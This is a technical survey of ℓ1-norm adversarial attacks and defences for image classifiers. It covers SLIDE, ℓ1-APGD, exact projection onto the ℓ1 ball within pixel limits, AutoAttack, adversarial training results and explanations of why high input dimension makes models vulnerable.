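SLIDE came within two points of EAD on every model. Croce and Hein later found larger differences on twelve CIFAR-10 models at ε = 12. They gave SLIDE ten restarts of 100 steps and EAD nine runs of 1,000. EAD was stronger by 0.6 to 2.6 points on the four models whose training included $\ell_1$ attacks. Despite using about a ninth of the iterations, SLIDE was stronger on the other eight, by 3.8 to 12.6 points.

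Both attacks depend on the gradient, which can be uninformative. An MNIST model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE but 15.0% under the pointwise attack. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the model's first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so a small change to one of them has almost no effect. The gradient therefore can't be used to identify which pixels would matter if they rose above 0.3, whatever the choice of m.

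### A random number of coordinates

Maini and colleagues changed the attack to draw m at random from the whole numbers between 5 and 20 at every step. They then move the m coordinates with the largest gradients by α/m each. They also exclude coordinates that would leave the pixel range. In their experience, varying m reduced the problem of misleading gradients.

On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 12 and α = 1, so a single step changes each selected value by 0.05 to 0.2. Training used 50 steps, and testing used 100 steps with ten restarts. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 images for three of their models. Salt-and-pepper noise sets random pixels to black or white.

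| Attacks used in training | Their $\ell_1$ PGD | Salt-and-pepper noise | Pointwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 16.5% | 63.4% | 49.6% |
| $\ell_1$ | 69.1% | 35.5% | 8.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ | 54.0% | 80.7% | 77.0% |

Their attack was by far the strongest of the three on two of the models but missed nearly every weakness of the third. That model had been trained against the same attack, so it probably learned to resist this particular search without becoming robust to $\ell_1$ perturbations in general. Tramèr and Boneh had a similar problem when they kept the percentile constant during training. They solved it by drawing the percentile at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, which puts m between about 15 and 614 on CIFAR-10, a much wider range than Maini and colleagues' 5 to 20.

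They did not test EAD, but Croce and Hein ran it on the model in the last row. Maini and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 54.0% for that model. EAD lowered it to 50.0%, while SLIDE, with the same number of steps and restarts as the original test, lowered it to 52.3%.

### The trade-off in m

A large m lets the attack reach many coordinates quickly, but it spreads the budget over some that matter little. More steps may not correct this, because the projection undoes a step of equal size in all m selected coordinates whenever they include every coordinate where δ is nonzero and the step has the same sign as δ there. The projection undoes a full sign step for the same reason.

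On a linear loss, the same m coordinates have the largest gradients at every step, so the attack spreads the budget equally over them and then stops improving. Its final gain is ε times the average of the m largest gradient magnitudes. The table gives this gain for a CIFAR-10 image with normally distributed gradient entries and no pixel limits.

| m | Share of inputs | Most coordinates that 16 steps can reach | Final gain |
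|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 16 | 3.7ε |
| 31 | 1% | 496 | 2.9ε |
| 614 | 20% | All 3,072 | 1.8ε |
| 3,072 | 100% | All 3,072 | 0.8ε |

Moving 31 coordinates at a time reduces the gain by about a fifth but reaches 31 times as many coordinates. Moving 614 halves the gain. On a network, the largest entries change from step to step, so the attack can keep improving for longer, but it still stalls once δ settles on a set of coordinates.

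This fits what Croce and Hein observed on two CIFAR-10 models, where both SLIDE and Maini and colleagues' attack soon stopped improving. When they tried several fixed values of m in SLIDE, the default of 1% of the inputs worked best on average, but the best value differed between models. Their own attack, $\ell_1$-APGD, instead starts by moving many coordinates for speed, then moves fewer as it goes on.

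### Searching for the smallest perturbation

A fixed-budget attack has to run again for every value of ε. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model err, so one run per image gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. Examples include EAD and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between classes towards the original. In Croce and Hein's tests with ten restarts, the Brendel–Bethge attack was stronger than EAD and SLIDE on eleven of the twelve models.

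Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, built such an attack from PGD by letting ε change during the run. Until the attack first succeeds, it estimates the required budget as

$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{M}{\|g\|_q},$$

where M is the margin by which the correct class still leads and g is the gradient of that margin. The second term is the exact remaining distance for a linear classifier. At p = 1, it is the margin divided by the largest gradient entry.

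After the first success, the attack shrinks ε slightly whenever the current image fools the model and enlarges it slightly whenever it doesn't. These adjustments get smaller over time, so ε settles near the smallest value that fools the model. Between adjustments, the attack takes a step along the gradient, projects the result onto the $\ell_1$ ball of radius ε and clips it to the pixel range.

These steps move every coordinate, but they can still produce sparse perturbations because the first steps are long. Pintor and colleagues tried starting steps with Euclidean lengths of 1, 5 and 10. On CIFAR-10, if the step's entries are normally distributed and the ball has radius 3, the projection leaves about 380 non-zero values after a first step of length 1 and about 50 after one of length 10. Step length therefore partly controls sparsity, as m does in SLIDE.

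On the robust CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, the fast minimum-norm attack reached a median $\ell_1$ perturbation of 3.04 after 1,000 queries, compared with 3.75 for the Brendel–Bethge attack and 4.79 for FAB, another attack that works along the boundary. These figures use the best settings for each image, out of 10 to 16 runs. With one setting for all images, the median rose to 4.28 for the fast minimum-norm attack and 7.02 for the Brendel–Bethge attack. The fast minimum-norm attack came within 10% of its final result after 48 queries, while the Brendel–Bethge attack needed 674.

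On ImageNet, Pintor and colleagues compared it with PGD at a very small $\ell_1$ budget of 1. It fooled a ResNet-18 on 38.4% of images, against 31.4% for PGD, and a VGG-16 on 39.8%, against 30.4%. Its lead was smaller for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, as expected if PGD's search is weakest at p = 1. Pintor and colleagues did not test SLIDE or EAD, so these results do not show how it compares with the repaired $\ell_1$ attacks.

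### The strongest $\ell_1$ attacks in recent comparisons

Comparing attacks at a single budget ε can mislead, because an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another. *AttackBench* (2024) scores attacks over the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. For each image, it takes the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool, and these perturbations together give the lowest known curve. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the lowest known curve at every budget.

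Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used this score to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks, including for $\ell_1$. They chose each combination on 17 robust models and tested it on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their algorithm started with no attacks and repeatedly added either a new attack or more steps for one already chosen, whichever raised the score most per query. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the model.

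For $\ell_1$, the largest combination used 12,000 queries per image: 9,000 for a minimum-norm version of $\ell_1$-APGD, 2,700 for Matyasko and Chau's PDPGD and 300 for the fast minimum-norm attack. A fourth candidate, ALMA, received none. The fast minimum-norm attack's share was small partly because it worked quickly and further queries rarely improved its result.

Scionis and colleagues compared the combinations with AutoAttack, whose $\ell_1$ version also relies heavily on $\ell_1$-APGD. Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models. At the usual budgets of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet, it matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13, with robust accuracy 0.6 points lower on average.

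Those gains required many more queries. At the usual budgets, AutoAttack averaged at most 3,682 queries per image on each of the 13 models, and the 4,000-query combination matched or beat it on only two of them. The new combinations therefore offer little to a user who cares about one budget, but they give the whole curve from a single set of runs.

The comparison leaves out SLIDE, EAD and the Brendel–Bethge attack, so it does not rank them against the newer methods. The new combinations also contain only gradient-based attacks, which can fail on models with misleading gradients. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses only the model's outputs to guard against this. In Croce and Hein's tests on one model with misleading gradients, accuracy was 20.2% under that attack and 74.5% under ALMA.

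## Pixel limits and a working p = 1 attack

SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues search the $\ell_1$ ball and then clip to the valid pixel range. Croce and Hein attribute much of the attacks' weakness to this approach. The usual $\ell_1$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but no input value can change by more than 1, so the corners of the ball, where the plain steepest-ascent step sends the attack, lie far outside the set of valid images.

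At the usual budgets, pixel limits matter much less for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks than for $\ell_1$ attacks. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 3% of them are too close to a limit to move by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 in the useful direction. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets a single value change by at most half its range. An $\ell_1$ attacker, by contrast, has to change at least 12 values to use a full budget of 12. An $\ell_1$ budget matched to 8/255 would be 96.4, which would require changing at least 97 values.

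### Filling values to their limits

Croce and Hein look for the perturbation that raises the linearised loss most while staying inside both the $\ell_1$ ball and the pixel box. Let $c_i$ again be how far coordinate i can move in the direction that raises the loss before it reaches the pixel limit. Each unit of budget used on coordinate i raises the linearised loss by $|g_i|$, up to a change of $c_i$. The best perturbation therefore moves the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$ to its limit, then the next largest, until the budget is used up.

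If we number the coordinates from the largest $|g_i|$ to the smallest, and let m be the smallest number for which $c_1 + \dots + c_m \ge \varepsilon$, the best step is

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,c_i & i < m,\\ \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\varepsilon - \sum_{j<m} c_j\right) & i = m,\\ 0 & i > m.\end{cases}$$

This is also what Boreiko and colleagues' box-limited step becomes as p falls to 1. Here is an example with four values and ε = 1:

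| Input value x | Gradient g | Room | Step δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | None needed | 0 |

The step gains 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.9. The steepest-ascent step that ignores the pixel limits puts the whole budget on the first value. Clipping then cuts that change from 1 to 0.2, so the step gains only 0.6.

### How many values the step changes

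When the input values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so are the rooms. The step needs more than n coordinates exactly when the first n rooms add up to less than ε, so the expected number is

$$\mathbb{E}[m] = \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} P(U_1 + \dots + U_n \le \varepsilon),$$

where the $U_i$ are independent uniform variables. Croce and Hein write out these probabilities in closed form and prove that for ε up to (d − 1)/2,

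$$\mathbb{E}[m] \ge \frac{\lfloor 3\varepsilon \rfloor + 1}{2}.$$

The bound holds because the sum of n such variables cannot exceed ε if n is at most ε, and stays below ε at least half the time if n is at most 2ε, since its median is n/2. For ε = 12, the bound is 18.5 and the exact expectation is 24.67. The average room per value is 1/2, so the attacker needs to change about 2ε values.

Real pixel values are not uniformly distributed, but the average room is still 1/2 if the gradient is equally likely to point up or down at every value. In a purely black-and-white image, for example, every room is either 0 or 1, so the step skips about 12 values that cannot move and flips 12 others.

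The expected number depends on ε but hardly on d. It amounts to 0.8% of the inputs for CIFAR-10 at ε = 12, and about 0.08% for a 224×224 image at ε = 60, the limit Croce and Hein use for ImageNet. This may explain why SLIDE's default of 1%, which suits CIFAR-10, was too high for ImageNet, where Croce and Hein tuned it to 0.1%, or about 151 values.

### What the box does to the scaling with dimension

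The dimension law failed at p = 1 because the gain depended only on the largest entry of the gradient. With the box, it depends on roughly the 2ε largest entries. If the entries are again standard normal and ε = 12, the box lowers the first-order gain on a CIFAR-10 image from 3.7ε to about 3.0ε. Moving to a 224×224 image then raises the gain by just over a third, compared with about a quarter without the box.

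Pixel limits have a more fundamental effect under matched budgets, which grow in proportion to d. The step then changes the same share of the inputs at every image size, about 6.3% for budgets matched to 8/255. The gain is a sum over this fixed share of the gradient entries, so by the law of large numbers it also grows in proportion to d. From CIFAR-10 to a 224×224 image it grows 49-fold, as at p = ∞, instead of the 61-fold that the ball alone would give. The growth is still 49-fold if the entries have a power-law tail, provided their average size is finite.

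The case p = 1 remains an exception at the budgets researchers use. Scaling the CIFAR-10 budget of 12 by the ratio of input dimensions would give 588 for ImageNet, but the usual values there are 40 to 75.

### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

A step can also leave the allowed set. When it does, SLIDE and the attack by Maini and colleagues project onto the $\ell_1$ ball, then clip to the pixel range. This always gives a valid perturbation, but usually not the nearest one.

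Let u be the perturbation after the step, and let $c_i$ now be the room in the direction of $u_i$. Croce and Hein prove that the nearest allowed perturbation is

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\max\{0,\ \min\{|u_i| - \lambda,\ c_i\}\}.$$

If $\sum_i \min\{|u_i|, c_i\}$ is at most ε, clipping alone is enough and λ = 0. Otherwise λ is the threshold that makes the total change exactly ε. As λ rises, the total falls piecewise linearly, and its slope can change only where λ equals some $|u_i|$ or $|u_i| - c_i$. An algorithm can sort these 2d values, go through them in order until the total drops to ε, and solve a linear equation for λ on the last segment. This takes O(d log d) time. Wang and colleagues had published the form of the solution in 2019, but without an algorithm or a running time. Croce and Hein discovered this earlier work after a conference had accepted their paper.

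The two-stage method gives the same formula with a different threshold. It sets τ ignoring the box, so that the total is ε before clipping. Clipping then brings the total below ε, so τ was too high.

The four-value example shows how much projecting onto the ball and then clipping can reduce the gain. A step of 0.4g from zero gives u = (1.2, −0.8, 0.4, 0). The projection subtracts τ = 0.5, leaving (0.7, −0.3, 0, 0), and clipping reduces this to (0.2, −0.3, 0, 0). This step uses only half of the budget and has a gain of 1.2. The exact projection subtracts only λ = 0.1 and gives (0.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0), which is the best step from the table, with a gain of 1.9.

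Clipping always moves a value straight back towards the original image, so the $\ell_1$ norm falls by exactly the amount clipped. Whenever clipping does anything, then, the attack ends up strictly inside the ball. Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection never has a smaller norm than the two-stage result, and that its norm is strictly larger under three conditions:

- The step has left the ball.
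- Its projection onto the ball falls outside the box.
- The exact projection uses the whole budget, or the step has moved at least one value to a new position inside the pixel range.

They describe part of the allowed set as hidden from the older attacks, namely the points that use the full budget and have some values at their limits. The two-stage method can reach one of these points only if its first projection happens to leave every value within range.

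Croce and Hein simulated steps of length ε on random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the two-stage method landed far inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE is in this range on CIFAR-10, where it changes 31 coordinates per step. Switching to the exact projection slightly improved both SLIDE and Maini and colleagues' attack.

### The $\ell_1$-APGD algorithm

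An attack that moved only 2ε coordinates at a time would still be slow, since a typical run has 100 iterations or fewer. Croce and Hein's attack, $\ell_1$-APGD, therefore starts with many coordinates and narrows the search as it goes:

1. Set the step size α to ε and the step support m to a fifth of the inputs, which is 614 values on CIFAR-10.
2. At each iteration, find the m largest gradient entries and move those coordinates by α/m each, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
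3. Project exactly onto the part of the ball inside the box, and remember the result if its loss is the highest so far.
4. After every 4% of the iterations, set m to two thirds of the number of values that the best perturbation so far has changed.
5. At the same checkpoints, compare the new m with the previous one. If it is at least 95% as large, divide α by 1.5, but never go below ε/10. If m has fallen further than that, set α back to ε and continue from the best perturbation.
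6. When the iterations run out, return the best perturbation.

Step 5 rests on a guess about what a change in m means. If the number of changed values has stopped falling, the attack has probably found roughly the right coordinates and needs shorter steps to adjust them. If the number is still falling, long steps on the smaller set may let the attack try perturbations it could not reach before.

The two-thirds rule also helps prevent the projection from cancelling the entire step, as it can in SLIDE, because the rule always leaves some changed coordinates unselected. When $\ell_1$-APGD continues from its best perturbation, the projection shifts budget from the unselected coordinates to the selected ones.

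If the best perturbation always had exactly m non-zero values, going from 614 coordinates to about 25 would take eight checkpoints, or 32 of the 100 iterations. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the average support ended up near 2ε, although nothing in the algorithm explicitly sets it to that value.

A variant starts with a larger ball, using a budget of 3ε for the first 30% of the iterations, 2ε for the next 30% and ε for the last 40%. It projects the result onto the smaller set at each change. On CIFAR-10, a run of 100 iterations would use budgets of 36, 24 and 12. The perturbations with the highest loss probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, where they take a long time to find. They are well inside the larger balls, so the attack can approach them from more directions. Croce and Hein use this variant to test models and the simpler version to train them.

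### Comparisons with other attacks

On two CIFAR-10 models, the simpler version reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in 25 iterations than SLIDE or Maini and colleagues' attack did in 100. The variant with shrinking budgets did even better. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 12 on 1,000 images for five of the twelve models Croce and Hein tested. Each attack had one run of 100 iterations, except EAD, which had nine runs.

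| Norms the model is meant to resist | No attack | SLIDE | EAD | Brendel–Bethge | $\ell_1$-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 87.1% | 66.6% | 64.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ | 84.6% | 53.8% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 50.4% |
| $\ell_2$ | 89.1% | 32.3% | 37.7% | 35.2% | 27.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 88.7% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ (a defence with misleading gradients) | 79.4% | 33.3% | 44.9% | 72.6% | 41.4% |

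$\ell_1$-APGD was the strongest attack on eleven of the twelve models, and on six of those it led the runner-up by more than four percentage points. The exception is the model in the last row, where following the gradient more carefully does not help. Croce and Hein also ran SLIDE with five values of m on each model and kept the best result. $\ell_1$-APGD, with no tuning, still beat it on eleven of the twelve.

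The exact projection and the checkpoints added little to the running time. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, $\ell_1$-APGD took 27 seconds, compared with 25 for SLIDE, 105 for EAD and 149 for the Brendel–Bethge attack. On ImageNet, $\ell_1$-APGD took 254 seconds and Brendel–Bethge took 3,612. At ε = 60, an ImageNet model with $\ell_\infty$ training kept 11.5% accuracy under SLIDE and 6.3% under $\ell_1$-APGD.

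The algorithm is still in use. Scionis and colleagues kept its sign step, exact projection and rule for choosing m in their 2026 minimum-norm version, and mainly changed how the budget evolves.

### $\ell_1$-AutoAttack

No single attack is strongest on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four into $\ell_1$-AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance:

- $\ell_1$-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with five runs of 100 iterations.
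- $\ell_1$-APGD on a loss that measures how far a chosen wrong class trails the correct one, also with five runs. This helps where cross-entropy is a poor guide to misclassification.
- FAB, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which sees only the model's outputs and has 5,000 queries.

Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to misclassification. Its original versions clip the result to the pixel range, which works badly at p = 1 for the same reason as before. Croce and Hein instead enlarge each candidate perturbation threefold and then project it exactly, which makes it sparser. On all twelve CIFAR-10 models, their version was stronger than the pointwise attack that Tramèr and Boneh, and Maini and colleagues, had used as a check.

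On eleven models, the full combination of attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points more than the two forms of $\ell_1$-APGD did alone. On the model with misleading gradients, accuracy was 27.2% under the two forms alone and 16.9% under the full combination, which justifies including an attack that needs no gradient.

Croce and Hein also compared $\ell_1$-AutoAttack with the best result for each image from five other attacks, which together had more than twice its computing budget. $\ell_1$-AutoAttack gave lower accuracy on seven models, tied on one, and was at most 0.7 points higher on the other four. Several published accuracies fell sharply. One model from Maini and colleagues fell from a reported 54.0% to 46.8%, and one that Xu and Yang had reported at 59.6% fell to 7.6%.

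### Training with p = 1 attacks

A stronger attack should also make better training data. The model that Maini and colleagues trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks resisted their own attack but few others. Croce and Hein reproduced this failure by training with ten-step SLIDE at its default of 31 coordinates per step. After about 4,000 iterations, accuracy under a 100-step $\ell_1$-APGD attack dropped close to zero, while accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. This is catastrophic overfitting, which in $\ell_\infty$ training occurs mainly with one-step attacks but here occurred with ten steps.

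Raising SLIDE's support to 5% of the inputs, or 154 values, prevented the collapse, but final robust accuracy was only about 50%. Training with ten-step $\ell_1$-APGD, which started from the same 5% but adjusted it at every step, gave 59.7%, the best $\ell_1$ result at the time and 7.9 points above the next-best model. Since both methods started at 5%, the adjustment probably explains the gain over SLIDE.

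The 59.7% figure is the worst case over the five other attacks. $\ell_1$-AutoAttack gave 60.3%, and the Brendel–Bethge attack alone gave 59.9%. Croce and Hein suspect that the model had overfitted slightly to $\ell_1$-APGD, since it had trained on that attack. They hypothesize that a similar but stronger effect explains SLIDE's failure. SLIDE's perturbations all have about the same sparsity, so a model can learn to resist that narrow range without becoming robust to the rest of the ball.

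Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* that moving only the top few coordinates strongly favours sparse perturbations, so the model overfits to those and stays vulnerable to denser ones. They report that this makes catastrophic overfitting more likely in $\ell_1$ training than in $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ training.

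Their remedy, Fast-EG-$\ell_1$, abandons the sparse step. It takes one step along the gradient, measured by Euclidean length, and then projects onto an $\ell_1$ ball:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\|\cdot\|_1 \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\;\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{train}} = 2\varepsilon.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with normally distributed gradient entries, a step from a zero perturbation leaves about 770 non-zero values after projection, 25 times as many as a single SLIDE step changes. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12. NuAT is another fast method.

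| Training attack | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD (several steps) | 55.77% | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-$\ell_1$ | 50.27% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 |
| Random-start FGSM | 36.29% | 0.76 |

Fast-EG-$\ell_1$ trains almost four times as fast but is 5.5 points less robust. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at ε = 72, it reached 46.74% in 22 hours, while NuAT reached 45.82% in 29 hours.

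Training needs the doubled budget. Accuracy under attack was 38.15% when training used the test budget of 12, compared with 48.85% at 18, 50.27% at 24 and 48.10% at 36. One reason is that spreading the change makes each unit of budget less effective. In a first-order calculation with normal entries, the dense step gains about 27 at a training budget of 12, while the best box-limited perturbation gains about 35 with the same budget. The dense step gains about 38 at 18 and about 48 at 24, so the training attack is no longer the weaker of the two. A weak training attack cannot fully explain the result at 12, because it should leave accuracy on clean images high, and that accuracy was 69.70%, the lowest of all the budgets tried. That run may also have become unstable.

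### Limiting the number of changed pixels

A related attack limits how many pixel values change, but not by how much. Researchers call this count the $\ell_0$ norm, although it is not a true norm. The pixel box prevents any value from changing by more than 1, so a perturbation that changes at most 12 values has an $\ell_1$ norm of at most 12. A model that resists every perturbation with $\ell_1$ norm at most 12 also resists any change to 12 values, or four full-colour pixels.

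The set of perturbations allowed under a pixel limit is not convex. With a limit of one pixel, for example, the midpoint between changes to two different pixels alters both and so breaks the limit. Gradient methods have difficulty searching this set because an attack can adjust a chosen pixel's value gradually but has to switch abruptly from one pixel to another.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, studied training with one-step $\ell_0$ attacks. This training also suffers from catastrophic overfitting, and the fast training methods for p of 1 and above do not properly fix it. Zhong and colleagues trace the overfitting to the one-step attack often selecting pixels that are not the most damaging. Training with several budgets helps to some extent. They also found that the adversarial loss is more rugged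 than under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ limits, so they propose smoothing it.

Robustness to $\ell_0$ attacks need not carry over to $\ell_1$. Scionis and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_0$ attacks with a limit of 120 pixels. The models' accuracy under $\ell_1$-AutoAttack at ε = 12 was 0.0% and 0.2%. Robustness transferred well in the other direction, with a model trained against $\ell_1$ attacks ranking third of 20 against $\ell_0$ attacks. These results fit Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis. An $\ell_1$ attack can spread a total change of 12 over all 3,072 input values, and training only on sparse changes does not prepare a model for that.

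### Robustness in 2026

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained the same kind of network as Croce and Hein, PreAct ResNet-18, using ten-step APGD and several optimisers. When trained only against $\ell_1$ attacks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the network finished at 53.2% accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks at ε = 12. With AdamW, it finished at 49.7%.

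Scionis and colleagues got a similar figure for a model that Jiang and colleagues had trained against $\ell_1$ attacks. The model kept 52.0% accuracy under $\ell_1$-AutoAttack and 51.7% under the Scionis team's own 12,000-query combination of attacks. It was the most robust to $\ell_1$ attacks of the team's 20 CIFAR-10 models, ahead of an $\ell_2$-trained model at 43.1%.

Both figures are below the 60.3% from 2021. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 test images, but the resulting standard error of about 1.5 points is too small to explain a seven-point gap. They also used a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs and a different learning-rate schedule, which could matter. Yan and colleagues set out to compare optimisers, not to break a record. The comparison shows neither a decline in $\ell_1$ robustness nor progress. The RobustBench leaderboard has no $\ell_1$ category, so developers have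 less reason to compete on $\ell_1$ robustness.

The SGD runs by Yan and colleagues also show how much robustness $\ell_1$ training loses under other norms. For each run, the table uses the checkpoint they selected by its $\ell_\infty$ robustness, so the $\ell_1$ figure is slightly below 53.2%.

| Attacks used in training | No attack | $\ell_1$, ε = 12 | $\ell_2$, ε = 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, ε = 8/255 |
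|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 84.1% | 53.1% | 59.2% | 17.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 78.6% | 8.1% | 58.2% | 45.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 79.2% | 52.2% | 64.9% | 40.8% |

Training on both norms, with one picked at random for each batch of images, lowers $\ell_1$ accuracy by less than a point and raises $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by nearly 24 points. It also gives the best $\ell_2$ accuracy of the three, although training included no $\ell_2$ attacks.

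Models trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks remain weak against $\ell_1$ attacks, even when they are otherwise good. The best two in Scionis and colleagues' tests kept 67.8% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but only 10–11% under $\ell_1$ attacks. On ImageNet, with an $\ell_1$ budget of 40, the accuracy of ten models with $\ell_\infty$ training ranged from 1.7% to 40.9%. Two of them had similar accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks (45.2% and 46.0%) but very different accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks (8.6% and 36.0%).

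## Whether dimension itself causes the vulnerability

Attackers can usually fool a model with smaller changes per pixel when the images are larger, but researchers disagree about why. Some attribute this to the classifier, because networks are nearly linear around each input. An attacker can therefore add up thousands of small effects, and the dual norm of the gradient measures their total. Others attribute it to the data, because in high dimensions most points of any widely spread class lie close to the edge of its region, regardless of the classifier. Godfrey and colleagues point out that both explanations can be true at once, but a better network could fix only the vulnerability that comes from the classifier.

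### The classifier-based explanation

The best argument that the classifier causes the vulnerability is that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved their √d law for untrained networks with random weights, so no property of the images can be responsible. They also think extra detail should make images easier to classify. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so real images do not meet the data-based theorems' requirement that they spread evenly over all the dimensions.

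The pixel-copying experiment fits this view. PGD training removed the effect of the extra pixels, so a more robust classifier for the large images existed, but ordinary training did not produce it.

Godfrey and colleagues also lean towards this explanation, because a linear classifier predicts their law for attackers who can change only some inputs. Their results support the dual norm as a measure of attack strength. But they kept the network and d fixed, so their results don't show why networks trained on larger inputs should be more fragile.

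Dai (2021), who prefers the data-based explanation, cites earlier work in which large sums of small effects were neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial images. It makes sense that they are not sufficient, because a large dual norm does no harm if the margin, the lead of the correct class, is also large.

### The data-based explanation

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a dataset simple enough to analyze exactly. Its points lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on.

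Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. To keep these errors as far as possible from the average point, it should gather them into a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface has to reach almost that far. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d. For an error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

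$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}.$$

With an error rate μ of 1%, the distance is 0.10 for d = 500 and 0.006 for d = 150,528. Doubling the distance would require reducing the error rate to about two in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points with d = 500, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. A PGD attack that moved only along the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When d was below 100, the attack found no errors. They then trained 60 more networks, using three designs and five training-set sizes. While their error rates were still high enough to measure, these networks were almost as robust as the formula allows, so making a network much more robust on this dataset requires making it more accurate.

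Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to the pixel box, which is a d-dimensional cube. It has three steps:

1. Take a class whose region fills at most half the cube. The other classes' regions then fill at least half.
2. Expand those other regions by ε in every direction. An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how little a set can grow when expanded, shows that they now cover nearly the whole cube. Only points outside the expanded regions are safe from attack.
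3. Let U be the class's highest density, relative to an even spread over the cube. The share of the class's images that are safe is at most U times the volume of the safe points.

The result for any $\ell_p$ norm is

$$\text{safe share} \;\le\; U\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\;\varepsilon\, d^{\,1/2-1/\min(2,p)}\right)\right].$$

If a class is spread evenly over the cube, then U = 1, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 leaves at most 0.6% of its images safe, for any classifier and any d. This budget is tiny compared with the Euclidean length of a random 224×224 image, which is about 224. Shafahi and colleagues note that Mahloujifar and colleagues soon followed with a related study that also covered attacks on training data.

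### What the explanations predict for p = 1, 2 and ∞

The exponent of d in the formula is 0 for p ≥ 2 and −1/2 at p = 1. The table shows how the budget needed for an attack should change when d rises 49-fold, from a CIFAR-10 image to a 224×224 image. The first-order figures assume a constant margin and normally distributed gradient entries that shrink as 1/√d. The cube figures are for budgets that work against every classifier, with U held constant.

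| p | First-order account | Geometry of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Falls 7-fold | No change |
| 2 | No change | No change |
| 1 | Rises 5.6-fold | Rises 7-fold |

The predictions are the same at p = 2, close at p = 1, and clearly different only at p = ∞, where the theorem is weakest. Only $\ell_\infty$ budgets well below 1 are of interest, and for these the formula guarantees little unless the class's region is very small. Shafahi and colleagues explain that some sets really do grow that slowly, so the weak guarantee is not a defect of the proof.

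Two simple classifiers illustrate the point. One checks whether a single input value is above 1/2. The other checks whether the sum of all the values is above d/2. For random images with d = 3,072, the typical (root-mean-square) distances to the decision boundary are:

| Classifier | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Sum of all values | 0.005 | 0.29 | 16 |

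The two classifiers are equally robust to $\ell_2$ attacks, but an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation 55 times smaller is enough to fool the one that uses every input. Fragility to small $\ell_\infty$ changes therefore comes from relying on many inputs at once, which the dual norm measures, and not from the geometry of the cube alone.

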